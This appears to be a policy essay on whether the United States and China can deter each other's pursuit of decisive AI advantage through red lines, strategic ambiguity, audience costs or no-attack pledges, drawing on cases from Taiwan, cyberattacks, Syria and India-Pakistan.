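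American officials have talked mostly about winning. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Trump as saying in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." A Chinese analyst who took this literally would conclude that Trump believes AI can give one country a decisive advantage. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already written that dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports.

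The table checks the main statements for the two parts of a red line, a limit and a threatened response.

| Statement | Source | Limit | Threatened response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel | Published by both governments | None | None |
| AI must stay under human control | Xi's remarks, in Chinese accounts | Yes, but very general | None |
| Humans must be involved in military decisions | Bessent's paraphrase | Yes, in three versions | None |
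| An intelligence explosion could threaten survival | Essay in a party journal | None reported | None reported |
| China may not buy the best American chips | American export rules | Yes, on purchases | Applies already, whatever China builds |

None of these is a red line for AI projects. The export rules come closest to coercion, but they give China no reason to keep its research below a certain level, because doing so would not free it from the rules.

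### Five ways to declare a line

A government that wanted to go further would have several choices, and silence is one of them.

| Choice | What it gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Precise public line | The rival knows what to avoid | Appears to permit everything else, and may force a response at a bad moment |
| Ambiguous public line | Covers developments nobody foresaw and leaves room to hold back | The rival may test it or misread it |
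| Private warning | The rival can comply without public humiliation | The rival may dismiss it, or the right people may never hear it |
| Pledge not to attack | The rival has less reason to hide and fortify its projects | The rival may not believe it, or may exploit it |
| Silence | Reveals and commits to nothing | The rival cannot avoid a line it has never heard of |

Governments can combine public and private warnings. A state might say publicly only that it would not tolerate a bid for AI dominance, and privately name the data centre it was worried about. The private warning could include secret intelligence, but it would be easier to take back, because nobody else would know if the state failed to act on it.

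Private warnings can be too subtle. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported on a meeting in Geneva the previous December, where Chinese officials spoke so indirectly that the Americans had to work out among themselves what they had heard. Most of the Americans present took the remarks to mean that China had hacked American infrastructure because of US support for Taiwan. A warning about an AI laboratory would concern much less familiar matters than ports and power stations.

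A government that stays silent about its red lines leaves its rival to learn about its intentions from other people, though silence is attractive while officials still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Chinese readers have heard about possible American strikes from press coverage of the CNAS proposals, and they have no official statement to help them judge how seriously to take the idea.

### Whether deterrence needs precision

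Hendrycks and Khoja regard a precise red line as only one way to shape what a rival believes about risk. Strategic ambiguity is another and continuing communication a third, and they recommend all three. Besides the example of the American power grid, they offer one from law. Statutes and courts often require people to behave "reasonably" without spelling out what this means, and the standard still influences behaviour. They name tax law as a rare field that avoids such terms and consider it particularly fragile. (Anyone who has met a tax adviser will see the point. Precise rules tell people exactly where the loopholes are.)

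The argument for vague red lines is strong for AI. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would encourage developers to train just below it, at 9 × 10²⁵, whereas a company told to avoid "reckless" automation of research would have to consider how other states might see its plans. Developers also change their methods faster than diplomats can revise a text, so a precise limit can become outdated.

The word "reasonable" works in law because an impartial court decides what was reasonable, usually after the event, and earlier judgments help people predict the next one. Someone who guesses wrong pays damages. Between two states, the one that feels threatened would be both judge and enforcer, and the other could lose a data centre if it guessed wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja expect detailed dialogue between states to clarify how each would respond to particular developments. That dialogue would have to provide the guidance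 that earlier judgments provide in law, which is a lot to expect when the participants cannot agree on what to call it.

*Cyber Red Lines* (Tennant, Nolan and House, 2024) found that experts don't agree on what a red line is. Their definitions range from a threshold that a government sets privately to "an unequivocal threat". The paper also reports a common worry that an adversary will operate just below any line, in the grey zone where nobody is sure that force is justified. Its own definition puts the line where an act is so grievous that most countries would accept force in response under international law. By that standard, AI research could hardly cross a red line today. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that building superintelligence is not yet widely seen as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger. They note that mutual assured destruction would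 also have sounded absurd in 1930.

### Taiwan, cyberattacks and Syria

American policy on Taiwan is the usual example of successful ambiguity. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 calls any attempt to settle the island's future by force a matter "of grave concern to the United States" but doesn't commit the United States to fight. China has not invaded, but for much of the time since then it probably lacked the ships and aircraft to succeed, so the policy is only part of the explanation.

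The comparison with AI is also weaker than it looks. Washington is ambiguous about how it would respond to an invasion of Taiwan, but an invasion is a clear trigger. An AI red line of the kind Hendrycks and Khoja defend would have a vague trigger, and the Taiwan record offers little support for that. China has probed where the trigger in the strait is vague. Since August 2022, its warplanes have regularly crossed the median line, an unofficial boundary they had mostly respected for decades, and no single flight has justified a war.

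Taiwan also shows how quickly doubts can grow about an ambiguous response. Biden said four times that American forces would defend the island, and each time officials insisted that the policy had not changed. Trump has called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip" with China. Officials again said that nothing had changed, but in September 2026 a White House review was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026). China's estimate of American willingness to defend Taiwan could have changed a great deal while the wording of the policy stayed the same.

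The United States has been vague about which cyberattacks would trigger a response and what that response would be. The Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 said that the country might consider using nuclear weapons after a "significant" non-nuclear strategic attack, including one on civilian infrastructure. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that no rival has tried to find out what counts as significant. In February 2024, however, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had spent at least five years inside some infrastructure networks, preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. The hackers had not caused a blackout, but the vague threat had not stopped them from getting into a position to cause one.

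A more specific red line did not clearly work better. In June 2021 President Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 sectors, including energy and water, that Russian hackers should leave alone. About two weeks later a Russian-speaking criminal gang attacked the software company Kaseya and disrupted hundreds of businesses around the world. Washington could not easily show that the Russian state was responsible. A government that found stolen research or a spoiled training run would have the same trouble proving which state was behind it.

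Obama's public warning to Syria only partly defined what would trigger a response. In August 2012 he said that his calculus would change if he saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". By December he was warning only against their use. In June 2013 the White House concluded that small chemical attacks had killed 100 to 150 people, and it promised the opposition more support in response. Whether those attacks crossed the line depended on what "a whole bunch" meant. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, by the American count.

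Obama prepared to strike, then asked Congress for approval, which he seemed unlikely to get. Before Congress voted, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by the following June it had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But it kept or rebuilt some of its chemical weapons capability. Another sarin attack in April 2017 killed more than 80 people, and Trump responded by firing 59 cruise missiles.

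Critics of vague red lines can cite the small chemical attacks in Syria before the large one in August 2013, which look very much like salami tactics. But the episode is at least as damaging to the idea that precision makes threats work. Nobody doubted that the August 2013 attack crossed the line, and more precise wording in 2012 would not have given Obama the will to fight in Syria. The episode also complicates the usual verdict that the red line failed, since the threat of force led to the removal of more chemical weapons than the 2017 strikes did.

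China has not invaded Taiwan and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, but Syria's restraint lasted only a year. In all three cases, the other side did much that fell short of the most flagrant act. With AI, the activity below the line is what makes a sudden leap to superintelligence possible, although a state that feared only a rival's leap might be content with the record on Taiwan and the power grid. Chinese hackers waiting inside a power company's network are therefore a closer parallel to AI development than an invasion of Taiwan would be.

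### What leaders lose by backing down

Public threats are supposed to be credible because leaders who fail to carry them out lose support at home. Michael Tomz tested this in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) by asking more than 1,000 American adults about a scenario in which a country invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out and kept to that. In another, the president threatened to push the invaders back but did nothing. The outcome for the neighbour was the same in both, but 33% disapproved of the president who stayed out and 49% of the one who backed down. Disapproval was higher still if the president had gone further before backing down, for instance by moving forces.

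Later experiments repeated the basic result and qualified it. Levendusky and Horowitz's *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012) found that a president lost much less approval if he said new information had changed his mind. Kertzer and Brutger's *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) showed that part of the penalty is for having made the threat at all, since some people dislike belligerence as much as inconsistency.

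Weiss and Dafoe ran similar experiments in China for *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019). Chinese citizens also disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force. But when the government made vague threats and did nothing, they approved of its performance more than if it had made no threats. This gives Beijing a reason apart from deterrence to prefer vague threats, which in turn gives Washington a reason to discount them.

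The cost of backing down fits into the earlier inequality for when an attack pays. Call it *a*. A leader who has made a public threat will attack when

*q* × *e* × *L* > *c* − *a*.

A leader who would lose 100 if the rival gained a decisive advantage, and 20 by attacking with an even chance of success, would attack once the chance that the rival's project would bring that advantage reached 40%. If the leader would also lose 5 by backing down, the threshold falls to (20 − 5) ÷ 50, or 30%. This makes the threat more believable, but it also means the leader will go to war on weaker evidence.

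For AI, *a* may be close to zero. Intelligence about a rival's laboratory will always be uncertain, so a president could nearly always find new information to justify holding back. Few voters would know whether a rival had fully automated its research. The experiments also described an invasion, which is easy to picture, and measured approval of hypothetical presidents.

A leader might worry more about opinion abroad. Tennant and colleagues cite research suggesting that the reputation of the United States may suffer if it does not respond when an adversary merely appears to cross a red line. Vagueness protects that reputation less than its defenders suppose, because an adversary can easily appear to cross a vague line.

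### A promise not to attack

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's progress in AI. Washington could adopt this commitment as official doctrine, support it by being open about its military posture, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it means to subjugate anyone. The two countries could also cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

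If a government believed the promise, it could leave its data centres in the open rather than alarm its rival by fortifying them. The promise would also suit the gradual progress that Mazarr expects.

He admits that there is too little trust between the two countries for promises to solve the problem on their own, and the record of nuclear pledges supports him. The Soviet Union pledged in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first. Western governments mostly disbelieved it, and East German military documents released after the Cold War showed that Warsaw Pact exercises were built around early nuclear use. China has made the same pledge since 1964, and many American planners still doubt it. The United States has never been willing to make one. Beijing might reasonably ask why a country that won't rule out using nuclear weapons first would rule out a cyberattack on a data center.

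*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy et al., 2015) found that Americans also disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it, although less than of one who threatened and backed down. If breaking the pledge added 5 to the losses from attacking in the example above, the trigger would rise from 40% to (20 + 5) ÷ 50, or 50%. The pledge would then restrain a government that put its chance of losing everything between 40% and 50%. A government that put it at 60% would attack anyway, although a rival most needs to restrain governments that are this desperate.

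Covert sabotage is a bigger weakness in the pledge. An airstrike would break it publicly, but a corrupted training run can look like bad luck, so a government could cheat without facing consequences. Each side would probably assume that the other was doing so. Mazarr adds to the difficulty by recommending that the United States hide and disperse parts of its AI industry while collecting as much intelligence as possible about China's. These are sensible precautions in case the pledge fails, but Beijing would see them as preparations to break it.

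The pledge also applies regardless of why a state might want to attack. A state that fears a runaway AI more than a dominant rival would be promising not to attack even if the other side were losing control of its AI. An exception for that case would be hard to refuse, but it would reopen the arguments about where the line lies.

India and Pakistan have a narrower arrangement that has lasted. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites covered. They have fought since then, but neither has acknowledged attacking a listed site. Keeping the agreement is largely in each country's own interest, because each could retaliate against the other's reactors and fallout could spread across the border.

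An AI version would protect only the data centres that each side declared. That would give both governments a reason to declare them, and an undeclared site would look more suspicious if spies found it. The two sides could begin without trusting each other's intentions, because the first lists could be limited to sites that satellites had already photographed. But China could not learn from the declarations whether an American data centre was running AI models for customers or using them to design their successors.
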